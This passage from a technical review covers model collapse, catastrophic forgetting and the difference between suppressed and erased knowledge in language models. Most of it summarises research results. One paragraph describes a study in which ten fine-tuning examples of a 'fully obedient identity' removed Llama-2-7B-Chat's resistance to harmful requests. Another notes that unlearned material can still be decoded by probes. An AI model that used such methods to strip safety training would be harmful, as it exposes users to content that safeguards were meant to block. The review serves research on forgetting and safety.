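After 100 generations, 37% of the variance remains with n = 100 and 99% with n = 10,000. The loss is certain for any fixed n, but it is very slow when n is large.

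These are averages over many runs, and a few runs whose variance happens to grow raise them. With n = 100, the median run has only about 13% of its variance left after 100 generations. Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n, which removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at σ² in every generation. The variance still shrinks towards zero in almost every run, because each generation multiplies it by a random factor, and factors that average 1 tend to shrink a product. For example, 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, but their product is 0.75.

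The collapsed model retains some information about the original data. In the version that divides by n, the mean drifts as the variance shrinks, but its expected squared distance from the true mean never exceeds σ². Suppose the true mean was drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10σ. The first model's mean, based on 100 samples, carries 6.6 bits of information about the true mean. A fully collapsed model, which produces the same number every time, still carries at least 3.3 bits. It is still useful for roughly estimating a typical value, but not for anything that requires rare values.

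### The experiment behind the alarm

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the idea widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024 after a 2023 preprint. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) credits them with the first formal account of model collapse and lists the three sources of error they identified: a finite sample misses parts of the true distribution, a model may be unable to represent that distribution, and training may not find the best model available. The bell-curve example contains only the first of these, sampling error.

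Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it generate text, fine-tuned the next model on that text, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better.

*Position*, a critical review of this literature (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), reports that perplexity in the preprint's experiment rose at first, then fell and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. That is an extra 0.17 to 0.58 bits of uncertainty per token. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced.

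Performance got worse in that experiment, but the decline levelled off. The training loop was also not quite closed, because OPT-125m had already learned from a large body of general text, and its weights carried some of that information forward.

### Rare items and the time to total collapse

Text consists of separate items, so a histogram is a better model of it than a bell curve. In another example from the preprint, a program draws D items from a distribution, uses their proportions as the new distribution, and repeats. An item missing from one sample can never return, so eventually only one item is left.

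Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the expected number of generations until total collapse is proportional to D times the entropy of the original distribution. Public text amounts to roughly a quadrillion tokens, so by this formula developers could train trillions of models before noticing that total collapse had begun.

That estimate is reassuring about total collapse, but rare items disappear long before then. In the same histogram model, an item that occurs once in the sample has a 37% chance of being absent from the next one, however large D is. The chance of surviving 100 generations is about 2% for that item, 18% for one that occurs 10 times, 86% for one that occurs 100 times, and nearly 100% for one that occurs 1,000 times. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect models to lose some rare data and say that nobody knows how much or how fast.

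Language models learn rules as well as how often sentences appear in their training text. A model that has learned English grammar can produce a sentence it was never trained on, so a sentence that disappears from the training text can return if it follows from a rule the model has learned. Arbitrary facts, such as dates of birth, can't return this way.

### Replacing the data or adding to it

In both examples, each generation's data replaces all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues asked what happens if developers keep the old data and add the new text to it.

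They worked out the answer for a linear model, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. Each generation labels the same T inputs with its own predictions plus random noise of variance σ². For a model with d weights, the first generation's error is

c = σ²d/(T − d − 1).

If each generation's labels replace the previous ones, every round adds the same amount of error, and after n generations the total is c × n. If the labels accumulate, the noise from generation i makes up only 1/i of the dataset when it arrives. Its effect on the weights shrinks by 1/i and its effect on the squared error by 1/i², so the total is

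c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which always stays below c × π²/6, or about 1.645c. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which the dataset grows just as fast but comes entirely from the latest model. The error then grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

| Training data | Error after 10 generations | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, fixed amount | 10c | 100c | none |
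| Latest output only, growing amount | 2.9c | 5.2c | none |
| Original data and all later output | 1.55c | 1.63c | 1.645c |

After 100 generations of accumulation, only 1% of the labels are original, but the training set still contains all the original labels. The hundredth model learns from the original data directly as well as through its 99 predecessors, which breaks the Markov chain that the strong claim depends on.

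Synthetic data still increases the error in this linear model. The first model, trained only on original labels, had an error of only c, so a developer who could tell which labels were original would do better to discard the rest. If all 100 batches of labels had been original, the error would have fallen to c/100.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the same comparison on small language models. They trained each generation from scratch on *TinyStories*, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories, and had it write a new dataset of the same size. The table shows the models' error on held-out stories. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and lower values make its text more predictable.

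| Model | First model | Fourth, data accumulated | Fourth, data replaced | Tenth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Same model, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama-2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

Training on accumulated data also meant more text and more training steps, which may explain why those models improved on the first one. But the amount of text doesn't explain the gap between the two methods. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained the fourth GPT-2 model on an equally large but entirely synthetic dataset, its error was 2.18, lower than with the smaller synthetic dataset but still higher than the first model's.

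GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the original *TinyStories*, so even the "real" data in this experiment came from models. Keeping that data in the training set protected later generations of models, even though people hadn't written it.

Accumulation worked less well for image generators trained on photographs of faces. The models ended up producing a single face when trained with replacement. Accumulation made the error rise much more slowly but did not stop it, and details such as glasses became rare in the generated faces. The model could still reconstruct glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, so it had retained the information but rarely used it, as in suppression.

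### How little outside data is enough

Borkar studies a loop in which each training sample has some probability of coming from an outside source instead of the previous model. If that probability is zero, the models converge to producing a single output, determined by chance. If it is above zero, however small, the models' distributions average out to the original distribution in the long run. Any one model may still differ from the original, so its samples give a noisier estimate of it than the same number of independent samples from the original would.

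Borkar proves no rates, but for the histogram program they follow from a short calculation. The share of the original variance that a model keeps, on average and in the long run, is

1 − 1/(N − (1 − a)²(N − 1)).

| Average number of outside samples per generation of 10,000 | Variance kept in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.5% |

A single outside sample per generation thus preserves two thirds of the variance. This model of learning is very simple, but a 1% share of outside data is far below the 70% that Straňák suggested might be necessary to keep 70% of the information. However, the outside samples must keep coming from the original source, and a sample this small will often miss the rarest items.

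*Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (Chen, 2025) proves a more general theorem. Each round draws m samples from the current model, mixes them with an outside distribution (the reservoir), and fits the next model to the mixture. Without the reservoir, the model's expected entropy falls towards a ceiling of log m, plus an allowance for imperfect fitting. For a million sampled texts, log m is about 20 bits, the entropy of picking at random from a list of a million texts. That is a severe loss of variety for a model of long texts, but not a collapse to a single output.

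Most of this result follows directly from Chen's assumptions. He requires the new model to have a limited divergence from the samples it learned from. His main example uses KL divergence, which is infinite whenever the new model gives any probability to a text outside the sample. In that case, the new model can only repeat the m texts it has seen, so its entropy cannot exceed log m. Ordinary language models break this assumption because they give every possible text some probability. The proof also requires a limit on how abruptly the slope of the entropy function can change, but Shannon entropy has no such limit near a probability of zero.

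Chen proves a lower bound on the model's entropy when some of the training data comes from a reservoir. If 10% of the data comes from a reservoir with 100 bits of entropy, the model's entropy stays above 10 bits minus an allowance for fitting errors. But random noise also qualifies as a reservoir, and it would keep the output varied without preserving anything about the original data.

Chen's own experiment with distilgpt2, a small language model, shows the same difference between variety and accuracy. He repeatedly fine-tuned the model on text it had generated from short prompts such as "The". When the model sampled its words at random and was trained on no real data, the text stayed fairly varied but perplexity rose sharply. Mixing 10% real data into the training batches kept perplexity low and variety high.

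### What counts as collapse

Researchers who agree on such results can still disagree about whether a model has collapsed, because they define collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Some researchers count any rise in error compared with training on real data alone, while others count only error that grows without limit. Still others mean a loss of variety, the disappearance of rare cases, or the appearance of text unlike anything in the original data.

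Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on accumulating data, and its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same result as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

The linear model allows both readings. After 100 generations of accumulation, the error is 1.63c, which is bounded but 163 times what the same amount of original data would give. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a paper by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists unless the synthetic share of the training data vanishes. That paper compares synthetic data with the real data it displaces, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether repetition keeps making models worse. The strong claim is about repetition, so the bounded error counts against it more directly.

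*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging a single series of models instead of the average over many, because a developer trains only one. The two differ in the bell-curve example when the variance estimate divides by n − 1. A few extreme runs make the expected squared distance between the fitted mean and the true mean grow without limit, but in almost every run the fitted mean settles as the variance shrinks to zero.

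Schaeffer and colleagues also object that many alarming results come from deleting all earlier data after each generation, which nobody does with the internet. They expect some loss of rare data, but neither a catastrophic rise in error nor unlimited growth. Two of them, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation study that this forecast relies on. The group acknowledges that theorists have not connected accumulation to definitions of model collapse other than those based on average error, and the vanishing glasses suggest that average error is not enough.

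### Selected and anchored synthetic data

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's output. A model's collapse depends on whether a path leads to it from an unstable model, meaning one that receives no information from a stable source. In the paper's example, one model trains only on another's output but doesn't collapse, because that other model draws only on stable sources. On this account, the synthetic share of a model's training data is a poor guide to its risk of collapse.

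Selecting which outputs to train on is another way to bring in information. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, 54 right and 8 wrong ones pass, so 87% of the accepted answers are right. If each new model matches the accuracy of its training data and the checker's errors are independent from round to round, the share rises to 97% after a second round and 99% after a third.

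If the checker instead makes the same mistakes every time, the 8 wrong answers that passed the first time will keep passing, and accuracy stays at 87% however often the developer repeats the process. The checker can also reduce variety, because correct answers it wrongly rejects disappear from the training data.

Human ratings, test results from running code, and searches of outside documents can all be used to check a model's output, and Chen counts human feedback and tools among his reservoirs. Even unchecked output can help preserve old behaviour when a model is updated on new data, as in the replay experiments discussed later.

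### Frozen models that rewrite text repeatedly

A model can also process its own output in a loop without any training. If a user asks it to repeatedly translate a text into another language and back, errors may build up in the text, but the model's weights don't change.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to translate 450 short English documents into another language and back 100 times. One news item began with a lorry driver being fined because his load had fallen off and wrecked a passing car. In the version after 100 round trips through Thai, a small car had received compensation because a large rock had hit it, and there had been an explosion.

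The damage depended heavily on the language. When Llama translated news articles, facts disappeared on average more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Mohamed and colleagues also sent news articles through four languages per round and split the work between two models. Another model judged that 5% of the facts in the result still matched the original after ten rounds and 4% after a hundred, so nearly all the loss came in the first ten rounds.

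Mohamed and colleagues' own tests don't support their claim that this degradation is inevitable. When they set Llama's temperature almost to zero and translated 30 articles through French, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Prompts that forbade adding, omitting or changing details also preserved more facts. And a user who still has the original article can start again from it at any time.

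In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had several models rephrase a sentence repeatedly, showing them only the latest version each time. When the models always chose the most likely token, they usually fell into a short cycle within a few rounds. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, kept switching between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". The text loses nothing further once it is in a cycle, and in this case the original sentence came back every second round.

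With random sampling, by contrast, GPT-4o-mini produced more than 100 distinct versions of each sentence on average when Geng and colleagues ran it for 500 rounds on 450 sentences. Between 66% and 76% of the chains, depending on the type of text, were still producing new sentences in the last 50 rounds.

Geng and colleagues explain that entropy can rise or fall under repeated rewriting, depending on the model and the starting text. The KL divergence between the distributions of results from two different starting texts cannot rise, which also follows from the data processing inequality. Suppose a model answers every request to rephrase by picking at random from the same 1,024 sentences. The entropy of its output rises from 0 to 10 bits, while its information about the original sentence falls to zero. The variety of the output therefore doesn't show whether the original meaning has survived.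 This also applies to the repetitive output of Qwen2.5-7B, which was not evidence that the meaning had been lost.

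## Experiments on whether fine-tuning erases information or suppresses its use

A falling test score is not enough to support the strong claim, because suppression can also lower a score, and only erasure reduces the information that the theorems describe. For example, a bilingual model fine-tuned to answer every question in English will score zero on an exam that requires answers in French, whether or not it has lost its French.

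In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity. The model had resisted every harmful request in their test, but after ten passes through these examples it resisted none. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and its safety score went back up to about 99%. This suggests that the original safety training had survived, but the recovery alone doesn't prove it, because ten refusals might also be enough to teach a model without such training to refuse.

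### Probes, context and relearning

Researchers have three main ways to look for information that a model no longer expresses.

The first method uses a probe, a small program that learns to predict something from a model's hidden states. These are the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) used probes that write free text from the hidden states of each layer. It tested models after "unlearning", which is training meant to remove chosen material, and found that the probes could still read most of that material. According to the paper, a model can fail every multiple-choice question about a subject while a probe can still decode the answers.

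A successful probe doesn't show that the model can use the information, because the probe may perform computation that the model never does. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be in a form too complicated for that probe to decode.

The second way is to look for a prompt that brings the behaviour back. This leaves the weights unchanged, but examples in the prompt may supply the missing information themselves. Failure to find such a prompt is also weak evidence that the information is gone. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) studied unlearning in Yi-6B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Where performance collapsed but was recoverable, adversarial prompts and sets of five examples did not restore it, but brief further training did.

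The third method is to measure how fast the model relearns. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus used this method on human memory in the nineteenth century. If relearning takes less practice than the original learning did, some of what was learned survived. Retraining also adds information, so the researcher needs a control, such as a model that never learned the material. Even then, the model may learn faster only because it is familiar with the names or the question format. Slow relearning doesn't prove erasure either, because training may first have to undo a strong suppression.

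### Facts that survive a collapse in accuracy

For a cleaner test, Zheng and colleagues trained a model from scratch on fictional biographies of 100,000 people, then on questions about them. When they trained it further on data about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

Zheng and colleagues then retrained copies of the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Although the retraining did not include the tested answers, accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies made during those 150 steps and to 96% for copies made at the end of training on the new people. Without the retraining, the final model got only 11% right. At most a few per cent of the answers had therefore become unrecoverable, and they call the rest of the drop in accuracy "spurious forgetting". In their account, the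 model still contained the information but no longer applied it to this kind of question.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) explains how thousands of facts can disappear together and return. Suppose a model gives Boston a score of 5 and Leeds a score of 2 as one person's hometown, and the reverse for another person. Fine-tuning on new people from Lima raises Lima's score to 8 for everyone. The model now answers "Lima" for both people, but the scores for Boston and Leeds still distinguish them.

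Palit and colleagues found this pattern in a small model trained on biographies. They pretrained it on two groups of people whose answers came from separate lists, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers came only from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as fine-tuning continued, and then slowly declined. When the researchers subtracted the average change in the scores, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained. Changes specific to each fact kept accumulating and caused that decline.

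The shared change reversed because the network rescales its hidden states to a fixed size, so a large shared component shrinks the part that distinguishes one person from another. At first this helps the model move towards the new list of answers, but once it has learned the new people individually, the shared component becomes a hindrance and training reduces it.

A lasting decline in recall can also be mostly due to suppression rather than erasure. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained model OLMo 2 1B on new facts. Its recall of old facts recovered when the new facts concerned invented people with random answers, but not when they concerned real products and their manufacturers. The researchers then removed the strongest direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored recall of most of the old facts in the second case too, while removing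 a random direction of equal size had no effect.

### Relearning with matched controls

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether a model relearns a fact faster because it once learned that particular fact. The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B and 576 invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". One copy of the model learned the fact, a control copy saw the name and the answer equally often but never together, and a third copy learned a wrong answer.

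After 100 steps of training on other facts, the copy that had learned the correct answer needed about 0.69 fewer updates than the control to relearn it. Facts the model had never seen took about four updates to learn, so the reduction was about 18%. The copy trained on the wrong answer had no advantage over the control, so practice with the question alone probably doesn't explain the reduction. Forgetting was only partial at that point, since the first copy still favoured the right answer slightly more than the control did, but its advantage in relearning remained after Zhou adjusted for that difference. The 18% figure is less certain than the advantage because it relies on a separate set of facts for comparison.

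*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar saving in speech recognition models that were trained on one language and then switched abruptly to another. Within 4,000 updates on French, one model's accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, almost the same as when the researchers scrambled the input to its output stage. Yet models relearned their lost first language 14% faster than other models learned it for the first time, and they did better than models that had started with a related language. Using probes, the researchers found traces of the first language mainly in the lowest layers, which process basic features of sound.

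A saving of 14% or 18% shows that something survived, but not how much. It is much weaker evidence of intact knowledge than the 96% recovery in the biography experiment.

### Deleting rules from an artificial grammar

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked both suppression and erasure in the same model. They generated their text from an artificial grammar so that they would know its hidden structure exactly.

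Each sequence starts as one symbol. A rule replaces it with two symbols, and the process repeats for each new symbol until there are 16 after four levels. In the main experiment, each of 24 symbols had six interchangeable rules at every level. Different symbols never produced the same pair, so the researchers could work out which rules had generated any valid sequence. The grammar allows 24 × 6¹⁵, or about 11 trillion, sequences.

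Luo and colleagues trained a model with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six rules for each symbol and fine-tuned the model on sequences from the smaller grammar for up to ten million steps. The deleted rules no longer appeared in the new data, but nothing there contradicted them, as if someone who had read both "sofa" and "couch" now read only "couch".

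They measured what the model generated by letting it write sequences and counting how often these used a deleted rule. The rate fell from about a half to nearly zero. Rules at the lowest level went first, and the time for level ℓ grew roughly as

k^(ℓ/2),

where k is the number of rules kept per symbol. With three rules kept, suppression at the top level took about five times as long as at the bottom. Luo and colleagues link this to the size of the first training signal, which is larger where deleting rules changes the next symbol's probability more. They acknowledge that their derivation is justified only for the lowest level.

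To measure representation, they took a sequence and replaced one kept rule with a deleted synonym. They then compared the model's hidden states for the two versions, using

q = (1/d) × the average of h(x) · h(x′).

Here x and x′ are the two versions, h is the hidden state after standardization, and d is the number of entries in h. A value near 1 means that the model represents the synonyms alike. The value was still near 1 when the model stopped writing with deleted rules, and it fell only after orders of magnitude more steps. Until then, the model could also predict a permitted ending almost as well as possible from a context written with deleted rules.

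The other two tests gave different impressions of the same model. When Luo and colleagues gave the model the first half of a sequence containing deleted rules, it understood that half but nearly always continued with kept rules. A researcher relying on this test alone might have concluded that the deleted rules were gone.

Continued training kept making the deleted rules less likely, so relearning them became slower even while probes could still read them. After the rules were suppressed but before they were erased, the model still relearned the upper three levels faster than an untrained network learned them. Once the representations had broken down, this was true only of the top level. The relearning test was run only once.

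### Why erasure takes longer

Luo and colleagues attribute suppression to a steady push from the new data and erasure to accumulated noise. Each training step uses a random batch of examples, so the weights also move in ways that have nothing to do with the rules. Their training method, Adam, makes each step roughly the size of the learning rate η, however large the gradient is. After t steps, a weight has moved about

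- ηt if every step goes in the same direction
- η√t if the directions are random.

The number of steps a weight takes to move a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η under a steady push and to 1/η² under noise. Suppose a weight must move 0.01 to change the model's behaviour. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a steady push takes 100 steps and noise takes about 10,000. At a tenth of that rate, a steady push takes 1,000 steps and noise takes about a million.

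The measurements matched both predictions at three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. Luo and colleagues also changed the training loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of symbols that were already very unlikely. Suppression then levelled off, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay.

The slow phase is an empirical result. It resembles the contraction under noise in the earlier theorems, but ordinary training doesn't meet their conditions. A failed probe also doesn't prove that every trace of the information is gone.

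Two changes to training altered when the representations were erased without affecting suppression. The first was weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, it would substantially shrink the original weights in about 100,000 steps if nothing opposed it. When weight decay acted faster than noise, the representations disappeared earlier. The second change was to pull the weights back towards their original values. A weak pull delayed erasure, and a strong enough one prevented it for the whole run, although the model still stopped using the deleted rules.

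### A language missing from the new data

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text. They trained a model with 34 million parameters on documents that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model largely stopped writing French well before its ability to represent French began to break down, which happened after about 100 steps, or 3.3 million tokens.

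To detect this, they compared the model's hidden states for normal French sentences with those for shuffled versions of the same sentences. The hidden states became more alike, which suggests that the model was losing the distinction between meaningful French and jumbled words. The speed of relearning was consistent with this measure. A model fine-tuned for 100 steps recovered its French almost immediately, while models fine-tuned for 1,000 steps or more took nearly as long as one that had only ever learned English. The results were similar when they removed English instead, and when they used Turkish in place of French.

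They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use only one style of indentation or text formatting in code. In these experiments, they found the two timescales only "in limited cases".

### What the experiments mean for the theorems

A brief fine-tune can sharply lower a test score while leaving most of the relevant information in the weights, which is consistent with the data processing inequality. Long training that does nothing to preserve an old skill can erase it. In the English-only experiment, the new text contained almost nothing that could restore the model's French, and the slow loss of French was close to what the strong claim predicts.

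The same millions of training steps that erased the deleted rules also improved the model's predictions with the kept rules towards the best possible. Its weights drifted throughout, but training on the new data corrected any drift that made those predictions worse, so the noise destroyed only information that no longer affected them.

In repeated fine-tuning, the total number of steps matters more than the number of separate updates. If each update starts from the last one's weights and the noise is independent, 100 updates of 1,000 steps produce about as much random drift as one update of 100,000 steps at the same learning rate. A developer can break the Markov chain and counter the loss of old information by training on old examples or penalizing movement away from the original weights. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting,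 although some remains because the model's capacity is limited.

### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that suppression and erasure can occur separately, but they don't show how many steps erasure would take in a large model. Llama-3.1-8B has more than 600 times as many parameters as the grammar model, and the amount of noise also depends on the batch size and the data. Luo and colleagues held the learning rate constant for up to ten million steps, whereas developers often lower it during training and stop much sooner.

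The artificial grammar also makes it unusually easy to remove a skill completely from the training data, whereas ordinary text rarely leaves out common facts and skills entirely. But real updates often contradict old knowledge as well as omitting it. When Luo and colleagues replaced one set of rules with another, the model went through a different sequence of forgetting and relearning, which they left for later work. They also did not test reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

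## Experiments on updating a model without loss

Ordinary fine-tuning scores a model only on the new data, so training can damage an old skill without lowering the score if the new data doesn't require that skill. Researchers can score the old behaviour as well, and then measure how much of it is still lost.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Martin Marek and colleagues trained models on new tasks without losing earlier ones. In their simplest test, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000 (which keeps only the last three digits of the sum). Under standard training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as it learned the later ones. The researchers then repeated the sequence with self-generated replay. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and had it generate examples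 of the earlier tasks, then trained the model on these along with the new task. This eliminated the forgetting without using any stored examples from the earlier tasks.

### Replay with the model's own text

With ordinary text, the researchers added a second term to the training error:

total error = error on the new data + λ × error on the replay text,

where λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. They measured the error on the replay text in two ways. One was ordinary next-token training, and the other was the KL divergence between the frozen model's predictions and the new model's. Suppose the frozen model expects "cat" with a probability of 70% and "dog" with 30%, and the sampled text contains "cat". Next-token training then pushes "cat" towards 100%, and only over many samples do such pushes balance out at 70 and 30. The KL penalty uses both percentages at once, so it gives a less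 noisy signal.

Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Standard fine-tuning taught it the mathematics but made it worse at predicting text like its pretraining data. The KL penalty caused the least forgetting, and the model's own samples worked as well as the real pretraining data. Next-token training on replay text caused slightly more forgetting. With LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, the model learned less and forgot more than with standard fine-tuning.

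Their largest test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model trained to answer users' requests. They fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Meta has not published the pretraining data, so the researchers had the model generate substitute text from only the marker that opens a text. The output resembled pretraining data, such as the title of a clinical trial and an account of Cinderella. With a KL penalty on such text, the model learned Verilog and kept almost all of its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Standard fine-tuning lowered that accuracy.

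Text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3, worked just as well under the KL penalty. But next-token training on the same text caused more forgetting than no replay. The researchers suggest that next-token training forced Llama to learn yet another new kind of text, while the KL penalty only penalised changes in its predictions. The old model's predictions therefore protect the old behaviour, and the text mainly determines where training compares the new model's predictions with them.

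### Replay and the data processing inequality

A model can preserve its knowledge during an update by training on replay text generated by a frozen copy of itself. The copy produces this text from the old weights and random choices unrelated to the old task, so the text contains no information about that task beyond what the old weights contain. The limit on what the updated model can hold is therefore the same with or without replay.

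Replay can keep the new weights close to the old model's accuracy, but not raise them above it. In the museum example, replay from a frozen copy can bring the stored answer's accuracy back from 86% after the careless update to the original 90%. It also preserves the old model's mistakes.

The samples here only have to stop training from damaging the old weights, whereas in a pure model-collapse loop they have to carry everything to an untrained model. Samples still protect rare knowledge poorly. If the old model would produce some fact once in 100,000 passages, a replay set of 10,000 passages has a 90% chance of missing it. Losing the fact would hardly change the average error on general text or the scores on three broad tests.

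### A model with no room left

Marek and colleagues found a case in which replay could not prevent forgetting without limiting new learning. They pretrained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter. At the usual estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, such a model can store 1.5 to 3 megabytes. When they then trained it on Spanish with a KL penalty, every improvement in Spanish made its English worse, and the penalty's weight, λ, only controlled the tradeoff between the two. A model of the same kind pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse in English.

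Small models trained from the start on a mixture of both languages couldn't predict both well either. This is good evidence that they lacked capacity, because they had no earlier training stage to forget. In a related test, the researchers trained each model until it reached a fixed standard in Spanish or had made 100 passes through the data. Every model reached the standard with a weak penalty but forgot a great deal. When the penalty was strong, the small and heavily trained models didn't reach the standard within 100 passes.

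Some released models are in this range. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, and Marek and colleagues put the highest figure for small models at 60,000. They used model size and pretraining error as stand-ins for free capacity and did not measure how much information the weights held. Replay also mattered more than size. With a strong KL penalty, most of the forgetting went away even in the smaller models.

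### The learning rate

Marek and colleagues pretrained small models on English until they reached the same error, then fine-tuned them on Spanish to that same error. Lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning reduced forgetting but took proportionally more steps, and below a certain rate, lowering it further didn't help. With replay, they could use a high rate and finish much sooner without the usual forgetting.

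In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend a low learning rate for developers without replay data. They fine-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on medical calculations and on matching products to shoppers' searches. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the models usually did about as well on the new task as at higher rates and kept much more of their general ability. Many studies that had reported severe damage used rates 5 to 20 times as high.

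The table shows scores at the low rate, averaged over three models. The general score combines tests of mathematics, programming and following instructions.

| Method | Medical calculations | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.4% | 69.2% |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 50.6% | 69.7% |
| Less emphasis on tokens the model finds unlikely | 50.1% | 71.7% |
| Average of the tuned and original weights | 19.8% | 72.7% |
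| LoRA | 18.1% | 49.0% |

Averaging preserved general ability best, largely because the model had hardly learned the new task. LoRA's poor result was largely due to one model, Gemma3-4B, whose general score fell to 12%. Biderman and colleagues had earlier found that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, so the ranking of methods seems to depend on the settings.

Lin and colleagues also prove a bound for an idealized model. If fine-tuning improves the new task by Δ, the loss on general data is at most

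k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where λ now stands for the size of each step and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term and leave the first. As an upper limit, the bound permits some loss at any step size but never requires it. Their experiments agree with that: low rates greatly reduced the damage, and none of the methods removed it in every case.

### Training on the model's own attempts

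In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from answers supplied by someone else. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised models that did equally well on the new task lost much more of their earlier ability, most steeply when trained on mathematics.

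Reinforcement learning and supervised training differ in whose answers the model learns from and in whether it also learns from incorrect ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two factors separately and found that the source of the answers accounted for the difference in forgetting. A model trained only on its own correct answers forgot as little as it did under full reinforcement learning. Another, trained on both correct and incorrect answers from an outside source, forgot about as much as under supervised training.

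They attribute this to how far the model's behaviour moves. Suppose a classifier is given a picture of a 4 and assigns a probability of 50% to "4", 10% to "8" and 40% to "9", and the new task accepts any even digit. Reinforcement learning drops the wrong answer and rescales the others, to 83% for "4" and 17% for "8". The new distribution has a KL divergence of 0.74 bits from the old one. Supervised labels might instead teach the model to answer "8" for every even digit, which is just as correct but has a divergence of 3.32 bits.

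In a small network trained on digits and pictures of clothing, the divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 71% for the language models. Measures of how far the weights moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in the small network, so they are a poor guide to forgetting. Supervised training could outperform reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing behaviour.

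Lin and colleagues count this study among those whose learning rates may have exaggerated the harm of supervised training. The study compares the best trade-offs across many settings, which partly answers this objection, but only if those settings included learning rates as low as the ones Lin and colleagues used. Shenfeld and colleagues leave open why a large shift on one task disturbs another, and whether the relation holds in much larger models.

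### A theory of old and new behaviour

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, derive forgetting from a very simple model. It shows the old behaviour with probability β and the new behaviour otherwise. Both behaviours are already perfect, and training can change only β. If they never produce the same output, supervised training on new data alone minimizes

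log [1/(1 − β)].

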